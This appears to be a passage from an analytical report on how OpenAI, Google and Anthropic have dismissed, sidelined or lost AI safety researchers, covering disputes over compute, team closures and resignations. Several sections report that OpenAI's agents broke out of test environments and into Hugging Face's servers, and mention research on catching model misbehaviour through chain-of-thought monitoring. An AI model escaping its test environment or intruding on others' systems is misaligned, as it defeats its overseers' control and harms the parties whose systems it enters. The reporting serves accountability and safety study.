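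No one has proved that any of the three leaked a secret, that OpenAI dismissed them for their views, or that its policies were as clear as it claims. Bot Mutiny noted that no outside review had tested either account by 11 October. None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI in the two months since. They worried that the company would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, but so far it has not, and in November it included METR among four outside assessors it had agreed to let in. That suggests OpenAI didn't object to METR as such, though it reveals little about what Korbak did.

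### When talking to an evaluator is the job

METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals, so the public doesn't know what Korbak told the organization. But a conscientious person in his position could easily break a confidentiality policy by doing the work well.

Suppose an outside evaluator has ten days to find out why a company's agents broke out of a test. On the third day, a Tuesday, it asks about a four-hour gap in a log. Its contact, a researcher at the company, knows that engineers were installing a new training system that night and that an internal message explains the gap. Company policy forbids sharing anything about training outside the company without approval from a committee that meets on Mondays.

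His job requires him to send the message, but the policy requires him to wait for the committee, which would use up six of the evaluator's seven remaining days. Most sensible people would delete the details about training and send the rest. Whether this breaks the policy depends on whether somebody else, reading the message later, thinks he deleted enough.

His job gives him a general purpose, to help the evaluator find out what happened, while the policy governs particular documents, so the two can conflict even when each is clear. Companies usually write confidentiality policies with journalists and competitors in mind, but an evaluator is an outsider whom the company has invited to see things outsiders normally don't.

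The company's contact for an outside evaluator will also seem disloyal if he does the job well. The evaluator is investigating his employer, so volunteering information the evaluator didn't know to ask for will look like working for the other side. He would seem loyal if he gave short answers and sent everything to the lawyers, but that might ruin the investigation. Korbak and colleagues write that close communication with outsiders was essential to building trust during the Hugging Face investigation. That is plausible, but gaining METR's trust may have made people at OpenAI trust them less.

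Balesni's work was, if anything, more awkward. He wanted companies to agree not to adopt model architectures (the basic designs of their models) that people can't monitor. To negotiate such a limit, companies have to reveal something about the designs they are considering, which are among the most commercially sensitive information in AI. An executive could sincerely support the negotiations and still be alarmed by what a researcher had sent to a competitor's staff, because permission to hold the talks doesn't extend to sharing every relevant document. Balesni says he removed the sensitive parts, but OpenAI may disagree with him about which parts were sensitive.

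Companies do need some limit on what employees share with outside evaluators. An evaluator may work with several competing companies, and its staff can't forget one company's methods when they visit another. An employee who gives an evaluator material it had no agreement to see has exceeded his authority, even if he was trying to make people safer. Even a well-intentioned evaluator can lose documents or have them stolen.

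It matters whether the researcher hid what he was doing. Someone who copies his manager into his emails probably believes he is within the rules, while someone who moves the conversation to a private account probably doesn't. It also matters whether the evaluator already had access to similar records, and whether the researcher stopped when told to. When a rule is unclear and an employee openly misjudges it, the fair response is to explain the rule and perhaps give him different work. Immediate dismissal makes sense if he concealed his actions or ignored a warning. OpenAI has referred to a wider breach, which could include either, but it has not publicly accused any of the three of hiding anything from it, and Wang insists that "none of this was hidden".

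### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first people to leave OpenAI "under suspicious circumstances". One precedent is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the superalignment team. In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information.

Aschenbrenner gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said the alleged leak was a document about how to prepare for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He maintained that he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such drafts was normal at OpenAI. He said that when he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

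Aschenbrenner believed that OpenAI fired him over a different document, a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He sent the memo to members of the board after a security incident, and said that the personnel department gave him a warning for doing so. When OpenAI later dismissed him, he says, it told him that the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this remark in the 2024 blog post *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* and concludes that, if Aschenbrenner's account is true, OpenAI retaliated against a whistleblower and admitted it.

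If the remark is accurate, a quieter employee who shared the draft but had never sent the memo would have kept his job. No other case here contains anything so explicit, but the only public source for the remark is the man who lost his job.

Mowshowitz had seen no denials of these claims when he wrote the post. A few weeks later, an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised but that they had not led to his departure. She also disputed his description of the company's security.

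The timing of the official charge favours Aschenbrenner, because he had shared the draft about six months before OpenAI dismissed him for it. A damaging leak would normally get a quicker response, unless the company had only just discovered it. But he doesn't deny sharing the document, and a company can reasonably treat its expectations about future AI as confidential even if staff talk about them at parties. Nobody has published the document, the policy or the earlier warning. Without them, and without examples of others who shared similar drafts, we can't tell whether OpenAI would have overlooked his.

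Aschenbrenner also described a conversation with a company lawyer that turned hostile. By his account, the lawyer asked about his views on AI and security, what he had been doing while the board was removing Altman, and whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter calling for Altman's return. A lawyer investigating a leak might ask about loyalty to establish a motive, but Aschenbrenner's opinion of how much security an AI company needs has no bearing on whether he leaked a document. If he reported the questions correctly, OpenAI was treating his opinions as part of the case against him, which is better evidence that it saw safety staff as possibly disloyal than any public statement about trust.

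Far less is known about Izmailov. OpenAI reportedly fired him for the same reason, but it did not say publicly what he had allegedly leaked or to whom, and he has given no detailed account. The fact that both men were named in one story doesn't show that Izmailov did the same thing as Aschenbrenner or was treated the same way. His case can't support either a claim of retaliation or OpenAI's claim of a leak.

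### Ryan Beiermeister

According to CNN, the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, one of its top safety executives, for allegedly discriminating against a male employee. She called the accusation "absolutely false". Beiermeister had opposed plans for an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT, but OpenAI said her dismissal had nothing to do with "any issue she raised while working at the company".

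A ban on sex discrimination is among the clearest workplace rules. If Beiermeister did discriminate, OpenAI had a proper reason to act, and her opposition to adult mode would not excuse her. The accusation also concerns a third person, who has an interest in a fair hearing and in his privacy. A responsible employer would therefore publish very little about such a case, so outsiders can infer less from OpenAI's lack of detail here than in the October cases.

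However, the same secrecy would suit an employer who wanted to use a weak complaint against a troublesome executive. The date of the complaint, the investigator's findings, and the penalties OpenAI has imposed on other managers for similar conduct could distinguish these cases. A complaint made before her objections would support OpenAI's account, unless somebody revived it after she objected, which would support hers. None of this evidence is public, and the fact that she lost her job after objecting is not enough to settle the matter, so both the alleged discrimination and the alleged retaliation remain unproved.

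### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

The best-known earlier dispute is much better documented. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied harms such as bias. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use, the prejudices they absorb from their training text, and how easily readers mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google was building such models at the time.

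Google told the employees who had co-written the paper to withdraw it or take their names off it. Gebru replied that, among other conditions, the company must tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. If Google refused, she said, she would arrange a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal group for women at Google's AI laboratory, complaining about the company's record on diversity and advising colleagues to stop putting effort into its diversity programmes.

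In early December 2020 Google refused Gebru's conditions and told her that it accepted her resignation, with immediate effect. It said it would not let her stay longer because parts of her email to the group were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Offering to discuss a leaving date does not seem the same as resigning. But an employer is allowed to refuse an ultimatum, and Google could fairly say that she had raised the subject of leaving.

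Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, defended the decision on the paper. He wrote that the team had submitted it a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and had ignored recent research on reducing the harms the paper described. Unusually, there is some evidence of how the company treated other researchers. Current and former Google researchers said that reviewers often approved papers at the last minute. One of them, Nicolas Le Roux, said that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for how well they covered other people's research.

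This makes the two-week rule look like a weak reason for blocking the paper, but it doesn't show why Google blocked it. Reviewers might have applied an unusually strict standard because the paper threatened a product, or because they thought it was one-sided. The dismissal also followed an ultimatum and a critical email, so even someone who had written a flattering paper might have lost their job by responding as Gebru did. Google barely denied that her criticism was part of the reason. It argued that she had expressed the criticism in a way that no manager should.

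Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru, and in January 2021 the company locked her out of her account. Axios reported that she had been using automated scripts to search her messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google dismissed her on 19 February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies several times, and had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequality and about Gebru's dismissal.

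Google described Mitchell's alleged conduct much more precisely than OpenAI described that of its three researchers in 2026. Almost every large company forbids employees to copy confidential files, and an automated search for such files would trigger security alerts no matter who ran it. Google's case therefore looks fairly strong under the written rule. The company also waited about a month between locking her account and dismissing her, which suggests that it did investigate.

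An employee who suspects discrimination needs evidence, and most of it will be in the company's own messages. The company can dismiss her for copying them, but if she doesn't, she may lose them on the day she loses her account. Google has not published the list of what Mitchell took, so outsiders can't tell whether she took only what she needed to support a complaint. They also don't know whether Google had dismissed other managers who moved similar files but had no dispute with the company.

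## Safety teams broken up or denied resources

A company can take away a safety researcher's influence without dismissing her. Suppose she asks for 200 chips for six weeks to study whether a model hides its mistakes. Her manager refuses because the training team needs the chips. She gets the next model nine days before launch, which leaves time for only the shortest tests. When she finds a problem, she learns that executives set the launch date at a meeting she no longer attends. Later, the company splits up her team and gives her a more senior title but nobody to manage.

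Decisions to break up a safety team or deny it resources could have ordinary explanations, because chips are scarce, projects run late and companies often reorganise. A manager might make them to sideline a researcher they consider disloyal without saying so, or simply because they have other priorities.

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff had felt pressured to finish testing the GPT-4o model in one week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

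### The promise of 20%

The best-documented dispute over resources concerns OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company wanted the team because developers were training models partly by having people judge their answers, and people won't be able to judge the work of systems much smarter than they are. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use huge amounts of computing power to scale up its work. It would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to see whether its tests caught them. The team gave itself four years, until July 2027.

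This plan needed a lot of chips, and OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The wording was vague, and a source quoted by Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%.

If OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023, the promise could have meant 2,000 chips in each of the four years. It could also have meant 5%, or 500 chips, a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. On any of these readings, the promised chips would become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company bought more. Once it had 100,000 chips, 2,000 would be 2% of them.

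### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's later growth can't explain the shortfall, because they were comparing the team's share with the 2023 total. The company gave the team a much smaller amount in the regular budget, which executives reviewed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra "flex" chips between budgets, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of *The New Yorker*'s April 2026 investigation, the magazine put the team's share at between 1% and 2%, often on the oldest hardware.

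Those sources were anonymous. Some feared losing their jobs and others their vested equity. Kahn's story appeared two days before OpenAI released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

Five of the sources said that the team found it harder to get chips after Sutskever voted to remove Altman, which looks like punishment, but another said that the shortage had existed from the start. Kahn's sources also said that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions to refuse the team's requests. She had supplied much of the material for Sutskever's memo against Altman, so she seems unlikely to have punished his team for his vote.

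A simpler explanation than perceived disloyalty is that the team lost its advocate. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman came back, and the sources said nobody else on the team had enough standing to win arguments about chips. The best evidence would be how often executives refused similar requests from other research teams, which OpenAI has not published.

### Leike's resignation and OpenAI's answers

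Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024, and on 17 May Leike explained his decision on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to put much more effort into security, monitoring and preparation for the next generations of models. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

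Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety work, not of treating safety staff as enemies. According to Goldman (2024), he ended by telling his former colleagues that they could bring about the change in culture the company needed, and that he was counting on them.

OpenAI then closed the team and told its roughly 25 remaining members that they would move to other parts of the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, the president, publicly thanked Leike and set out their own approach. According to Kahn, they wanted much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was building and less on theories about how to make future models safe.

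That was a disagreement about research. Someone who believes that developers learn to control AI by testing each model as they build it could honestly think that a separate superintelligence team was a poor use of chips. But OpenAI had made a public promise, and people joined the team because of it. If the company had changed its mind about the research, it should have said so before the team's leaders resigned.

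A few months later OpenAI gave a different answer, telling US senators that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it was still keeping the promise. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". But OpenAI promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and described this as additional to its existing work on making products like ChatGPT safe. If the company now counts ChatGPT's safeguards towards the 20%, it has changed the promise.

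### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The next team OpenAI closed was AGI Readiness, and this closure involved much less conflict. The team advised the company on how well it and the rest of the world were preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things as well as people. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", but added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He wanted to work on AI policy from outside the industry, with more independence and fewer limits on what he could publish.

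When Brundage chose to leave, OpenAI moved his team's economists to its new chief economist and spread the rest among other teams. It also offered to support his next project, which companies don't usually do for someone they consider disloyal. Still, OpenAI chose not to appoint a new leader and keep the team together, so his departure ended a group whose job was to tell the company that it wasn't ready.

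Murati had announced her departure a month before Brundage did. According to Fortune (2024), she had often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and more commercially minded colleagues.

Brundage arranged for some of his projects to move to a new team called Mission Alignment, led by Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created the team in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The team had seven employees, and much of its work was explaining the mission to staff and the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* therefore overstates the resemblance when it calls the team Superalignment's successor.

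By February 2026 OpenAI had closed this team as well. It moved the seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". The company called the change routine. Achiam said he would study how the world might change in response to AI, and named one colleague he would work with. In July he told staff he was leaving after nine years of safety research, Zeff reported in *WIRED*.

A chief futurist without a team can't assign anyone to test an idea, though he might have more influence than the manager of a small team if the chief executive listens to him. No public evidence shows whether this is true of Achiam. The changes also disrupted the work. A project that moved from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment in late 2024 needed a third team sixteen months later, and the people on it might never have heard of the project.

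### The preparedness post

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, has changed leaders often. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it up in 2023. In July 2024 the company moved him to another research job, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over but had stepped down by April 2025, and he later ran recruiting. The company was advertising for a new head in December 2025, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. He held the post for about five months.

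None of the three has said publicly that OpenAI moved him because of a warning he gave. The turnover may still have weakened the team, because a new head needs time to learn which executives will listen and which tests they tend to dispute.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after revealing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* repeats the newspaper's account that existing teams had taken over different parts of the work, such as cybersecurity and biological risks. Brockman said the changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

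OpenAI denied disbanding its preparedness team and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its earlier story and said it understood that the only change was Scandinaro's departure from the post. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) added the company's denial but noted that nobody disputed the arrangement.

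The disagreement is largely about whether "disbanded" is the right word. In both accounts, different people lead the work on different dangers, and nobody's only job is to run preparedness. That could matter when a model comes close to several limits at once, for example if one specialist finds it just short of dangerous at hacking and another finds it just short of dangerous in biology. Somebody has to combine the two results and have enough authority to delay the launch. On OpenAI's account, that would probably be Jain, who also manages the rest of the company's safety work.

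Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI. This subject is narrower than his old one but may well be as important, so the move isn't necessarily a demotion.

### What happened to the research

Superalignment's best-known experiment, published in December 2023, tested weak-to-strong generalization. The researchers had a small model, roughly as capable as GPT-2, label examples, and then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. The small model stood in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. On language tasks, the trained GPT-4 typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was much better than its supervisor but well below what GPT-4 could do.

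Twelve people wrote that paper, and at least seven of them had left OpenAI by August 2024. Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Fortune (2024) listed the other three, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, among the safety researchers who had left.

OpenAI published some of the team's other work in the summer of 2024, after the team had closed. The papers covered using AI to find errors in computer code, training models to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow, and identifying concepts inside GPT-4. Researchers can take months to publish finished work, so these papers don't prove that the programme survived.

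OpenAI continued to study how people can supervise powerful models, though by a different method. Bowen Baker, who also co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, stayed at OpenAI and later led research there on catching misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were working on the same subject when OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026.

Leike took much of the original programme to Anthropic. In 2025 he and Burns helped write an Anthropic paper on training models without human labels, a problem close to the one they had studied at OpenAI. A competitor gained some of the research that OpenAI had declined to support. The public lost less than the closure suggests, since both companies publish at least some of their safety work. OpenAI probably lost more, because a published paper can't replace the people who know how to apply it to the company's own models.

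It is much harder to find out which work stopped altogether. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Experiments that never ran produce no papers, and nobody has published a list of them. OpenAI no longer has a team with a public deadline for solving superintelligence alignment, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is behind schedule.

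OpenAI has since returned to some of the same problems. The newsletter *MTS* describes a 2026 job advertisement for researchers to work on the safety of self-improving AI. The advertisement lists scalable oversight, which Superalignment also studied, along with automated auditing and ways to detect a loss of control over a model. In the newsletter's view, the Hugging Face break-in made people at OpenAI take misalignment much more seriously. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is increasing the computing power it devotes to understanding how its systems reason and act. Outsiders can't check this without figures, which they never had for the 20% of computing power promised to Superalignment.

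OpenAI has also given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. When it announced the grant, OpenAI wrote that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and that outsiders often find such research difficult. If so, the grant can't make up for the experiments that Superalignment had too few chips to run.

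### Whether integration gives safety staff more influence

OpenAI's leaders say they want safety staff closer to the people who build the models. In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, a research vice president who would lead both research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in the same change. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training and releasing models faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, as Zeff reported.

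This argument is reasonable because a separate team may see a model only when it is nearly finished and any delay is expensive. A researcher who works alongside the engineers might notice a fault in the second week of development, when fixing it would take a day. Her colleagues would also know her, so they might be less likely to assume she is trying to obstruct them. The Next Web adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them.

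But a researcher who works for the launch team may have a boss who wants to launch. If that boss also decides her bonus, she has a reason to understate her doubts. The nuclear advisers who promoted safety culture wanted large organisations to have an independent safety unit. Glaese now has to weigh research against safety herself, and the chief executive may never hear about disagreements she settles.

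Reorganising also takes time and attention, so even a move to a better structure can make things worse for a few months. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a *WIRED* report that OpenAI's alignment teams were in the middle of a messy reorganisation when the company found that its models had escaped from their test environments.

Other developers have made similar choices. In November 2023, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products, saying this would bring them closer to product development. No public quarrel about loyalty, like the one over Altman's removal, came before the change, so companies evidently don't need to distrust safety staff to break up their teams.

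Google DeepMind, by contrast, combined several groups into a single organisation for AI safety and alignment in early 2024, within its research laboratory. Rohin Shah and colleagues, who work on the long-term risks of AI there, said that August that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. A safety team can therefore grow while reporting to research leaders. But a larger team doesn't always get what it wants. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public weeks before publishing a safety report on it.

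OpenAI's new arrangement has had one important test, in August 2026, when the company slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold OpenAI had defined as critical. The slowdown counts in favour of integration, or at least against the idea that the July changes left nobody able to stop a model. But it is weak evidence, because regulators and reporters were already watching OpenAI closely after the Hugging Face break-in. A delay that cost the company a lot of money when few outsiders were paying attention would be more convincing.

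OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing figures from before and after July 2026. It could report how many days safety staff had access to each model before launch, how often their objections delayed or changed a release, and how often executives approved their requests for chips compared with other researchers' requests. These figures would fit naturally in the company's safety reports, although David Robinson, who led the writing of those reports, has since quit and criticised the company's culture.

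Some of the figures could have more than one explanation. If safety staff made 30 formal objections in the year before the change and 10 in the year after, they might be solving problems earlier, as Chen hoped, or they might have given up. The number of serious faults that users and outside evaluators found after each launch would help to show which, because it should also fall if integration were working.

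## Who leaves, where they go and what retention figures show

The best-known people to leave AI companies in 2026 mostly complained about something other than being forced out for disloyalty. If companies were forcing safety researchers out for that reason, some of them would presumably say so once they had left.

### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns from a large amount of text, before its developers shape how it behaves. Coxon had chosen Anthropic for its reputation on safety, but he was not a safety researcher, since his work made models more capable.

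Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, but he criticised them for different things. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. The criticism of Anthropic is harder to answer, because OpenAI could try to make its staff take the risks more seriously, whereas on Coxon's account Anthropic's staff already do and haven't slowed down.

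In The Next Web's summary, Coxon thought that the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under, and that private companies should not decide on their own to build such powerful systems. He did not call the work a sham. Axios' *Scoop* reported that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would "have to cut corners". He also sensed "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" that could help people justify pushing ahead. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such fears would count as enmity, which leads teams to cut back on safety.

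Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Employees' first shares vest after six, so he gave up all his equity in the company. Sceptics often suspect that people who warn of human extinction are advertising how powerful their employer's product is. Coxon replied that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which seems a fair answer. He still had equity in OpenAI and might have gained from harming Anthropic, but that motive seems unlikely because he attacked OpenAI in the same post.

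Axios called him a whistleblower, though he disclosed no particular act of wrongdoing. Four months is also a short time to judge a company. His testimony is probably most useful on what his colleagues believed, because he discussed his decision with "many" of them before leaving, according to The Bhutanese. They broadly agreed with him about the risks. He thought they stayed out of a kind of fatalism, having accepted that the race would happen and that they could only try to make their own work as safe as possible.

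Fortune (2026) reported that his post had more than 150 million views within two days. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), some of his former colleagues publicly supported him, and neither company immediately responded to questions. Anthropic had recently said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

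BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon decided to leave the AI industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he urged other researchers to reconsider their work and perhaps use "this moment to call for different conditions". Researchers can do that while keeping their jobs, so he was asking for less than a mass resignation.

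### Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 and posted his letter to colleagues. He wrote that "the world is in peril", and not only from AI, and in a footnote quoted by Gizmodo he called the wider trouble a "poly-crisis". He came closest to criticising Anthropic when he said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He also mentioned constant pressure to set aside what matters most, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, but he named no decision he opposed. He planned to become "invisible" and study poetry.

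Two days later Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT. In her view, users had given the chatbot an unprecedented "archive of human candor", and the company could end up exploiting it, much as Facebook had exploited what it knew about people. OpenAI said it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected these promises to weaken because the company was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules". Like Coxon, she was predicting the effects of commercial pressure, and she did not accuse the company of having already broken its promises.

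None of the three publicly alleged that their company had mistreated them. Coxon and Hitzig objected to their companies' direction. Sharma described pressure but no punishment, and it is hard to tell from his letter what he wanted Anthropic to do differently.

Sharma was also the only one of the three with a clear safety job. Press coverage tended to obscure this. Tech Brew grouped him and Hitzig with Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI who left the same week, and concluded that people responsible for keeping AI safe were leaving over ethical concerns. But Wu and Ba posted friendly farewells, and Musk suggested that he had pushed them out.

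### Other reasons for leaving

Joe Benton worked on Anthropic's safety team until late August 2026, so his account bears more directly on safety staff than Coxon's does. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he said he was joining METR, the nonprofit evaluator. He thought competition pushed every frontier company to put too little effort into safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in partly through luck. He also thought a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and he wanted to help show that independent checks were possible. He did not complain about how Anthropic had treated him, and he described his former manager and colleagues with respect.

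Miles Brundage also left OpenAI for more independence. Jan Leike's complaint was more about how his team was treated, as he said it had struggled to get computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo went further, telling Goldman in August 2024 that people who focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized" at OpenAI.

Kokotajlo also accused OpenAI of a kind of disloyalty, calling its opposition to SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". He said the plan was for AI companies to assess the long-term risks and promise to act when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and for lawmakers to then use the results as a template. A manager may see a researcher's support for such a bill as disloyal when the researcher believes the company had already abandoned a shared plan.

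People's public reasons for resigning can be incomplete. A researcher whose manager had stopped inviting her to meetings might write about the risks to humanity instead, because that sounds less like a grudge and won't worry her next employer. Some people may still be under agreements not to criticise the company. A company might also dismiss a critic before she resigns, so her case would not appear among the resignations. The resignations are therefore decent evidence that many people leave over a company's direction, but weak evidence that it treats its remaining critics well.

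### What the departure figures count

The best-known figure is Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left by August 2024. That is a loss of about 47%, which Fortune's headline rounded to "nearly half". Kokotajlo knew the group well but had resigned that April. OpenAI defended its safety record in reply but didn't offer a different number.

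Goldman's story names ten people who had left, including Leike and Ilya Sutskever. Adding Kokotajlo, his former colleague William Saunders, and Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI dismissed that spring, brings the total to fourteen. This matches Kokotajlo's count but may be a coincidence, since Goldman does not list the people Kokotajlo was counting. If he did include Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, his description of the departures as "people sort of individually giving up" would not fit those two, who had not chosen to go.

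The total of 30 is harder to check. OpenAI's Superalignment team alone still had roughly 25 members when the company closed it in May 2024. Kokotajlo may have left some of them out, or he may have thought that very few people elsewhere in the company worked on AGI safety. If the true total was 40, fourteen departures would be 35%. His estimate at least separates people who worked on future AI systems from the rest of the company, though it excludes staff who worked on the safety of current products.

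Tech Brew notes that turnover is normal at large technology companies. If 15% of researchers left in an ordinary year, a group of 30 would lose about three people in eight months, and at 30% a year it would lose about six. Fourteen people left this group, well above either figure. But the group had lost both its leaders, and OpenAI had then broken up the group's largest team. Many members might have left after that even if they had worked on something other than safety. A fairer comparison would be with a product team that had gone through the same changes, or with OpenAI's other researchers over the same months.

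Other figures are easier to check but measure different things. At least seven of the twelve people who wrote OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper had left within nine months of its publication. Anyone can check the author list, but the count covers a single project and includes two dismissals. By February 2026 half of xAI's founders had left, according to Tech Brew, but founders aren't a sample of safety staff. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least five notable resignations or mass statements over safety since 2023. That count mixes people who left with people who signed letters and stayed, and calculating a rate would require the number of people who could have left.

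Growth figures also don't show how many people left. Google DeepMind's safety researchers said in August 2024 that their team had grown by 37% so far that year. A team of 100 could grow that much by hiring 37 people and losing nobody, or by hiring 77 and losing 40.

For 2025 and 2026, the public knows the names of people who left but not the departure rate for safety staff. Among those named, Coxon, Leike and Collin Burns went from OpenAI to Anthropic, while Dylan Scandinaro and Tomek Korbak went from Anthropic to OpenAI. Five people are too few to show which company is better at keeping safety staff, and reporters mostly notice well-known people. Outsiders could count many more moves from online career profiles, but many researchers at these companies have the title "member of technical staff", whether they train models or test them for danger.

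A company could produce a much better figure from its personnel records. It would list everyone who did safety work on 1 January, count how many still did a year later, and do the same for its other researchers. It should separate resignations from dismissals and from moves within the company. Kokotajlo said that some members of the Superalignment team stayed at OpenAI and continued similar work on other teams. But Joaquin Quiñonero Candela went from leading OpenAI's Preparedness team to running recruiting. A company-wide retention rate would count him as retained, although he no longer worked on safety.

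### When the most worried people leave first

Hirschman expected the members who care most about quality to be among the first to leave a declining organisation. This pattern may not show up in a company's overall departure rate.

Suppose a company has 400 researchers, of whom 100 are very worried about its direction. Each year 40% of the worried ones leave, compared with 15% of the others. In the first year the company loses 40 worried researchers and 45 others. If it replaces none of them, 60 of the remaining 315 are very worried, so their share has fallen from 25% to 19%. After another year it is 14%.

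The company lost 85 of its 400 researchers in the first year, or 21%. The overall rate would have been the same if 21% of each group had left, but the share of worried researchers would then have stayed at 25%. A journalist who knew only the overall rate couldn't tell which had happened.

Most companies replace people who leave, so the result depends on whom they hire. The table compares three versions of the example. In the second and third, the company fills every vacancy.

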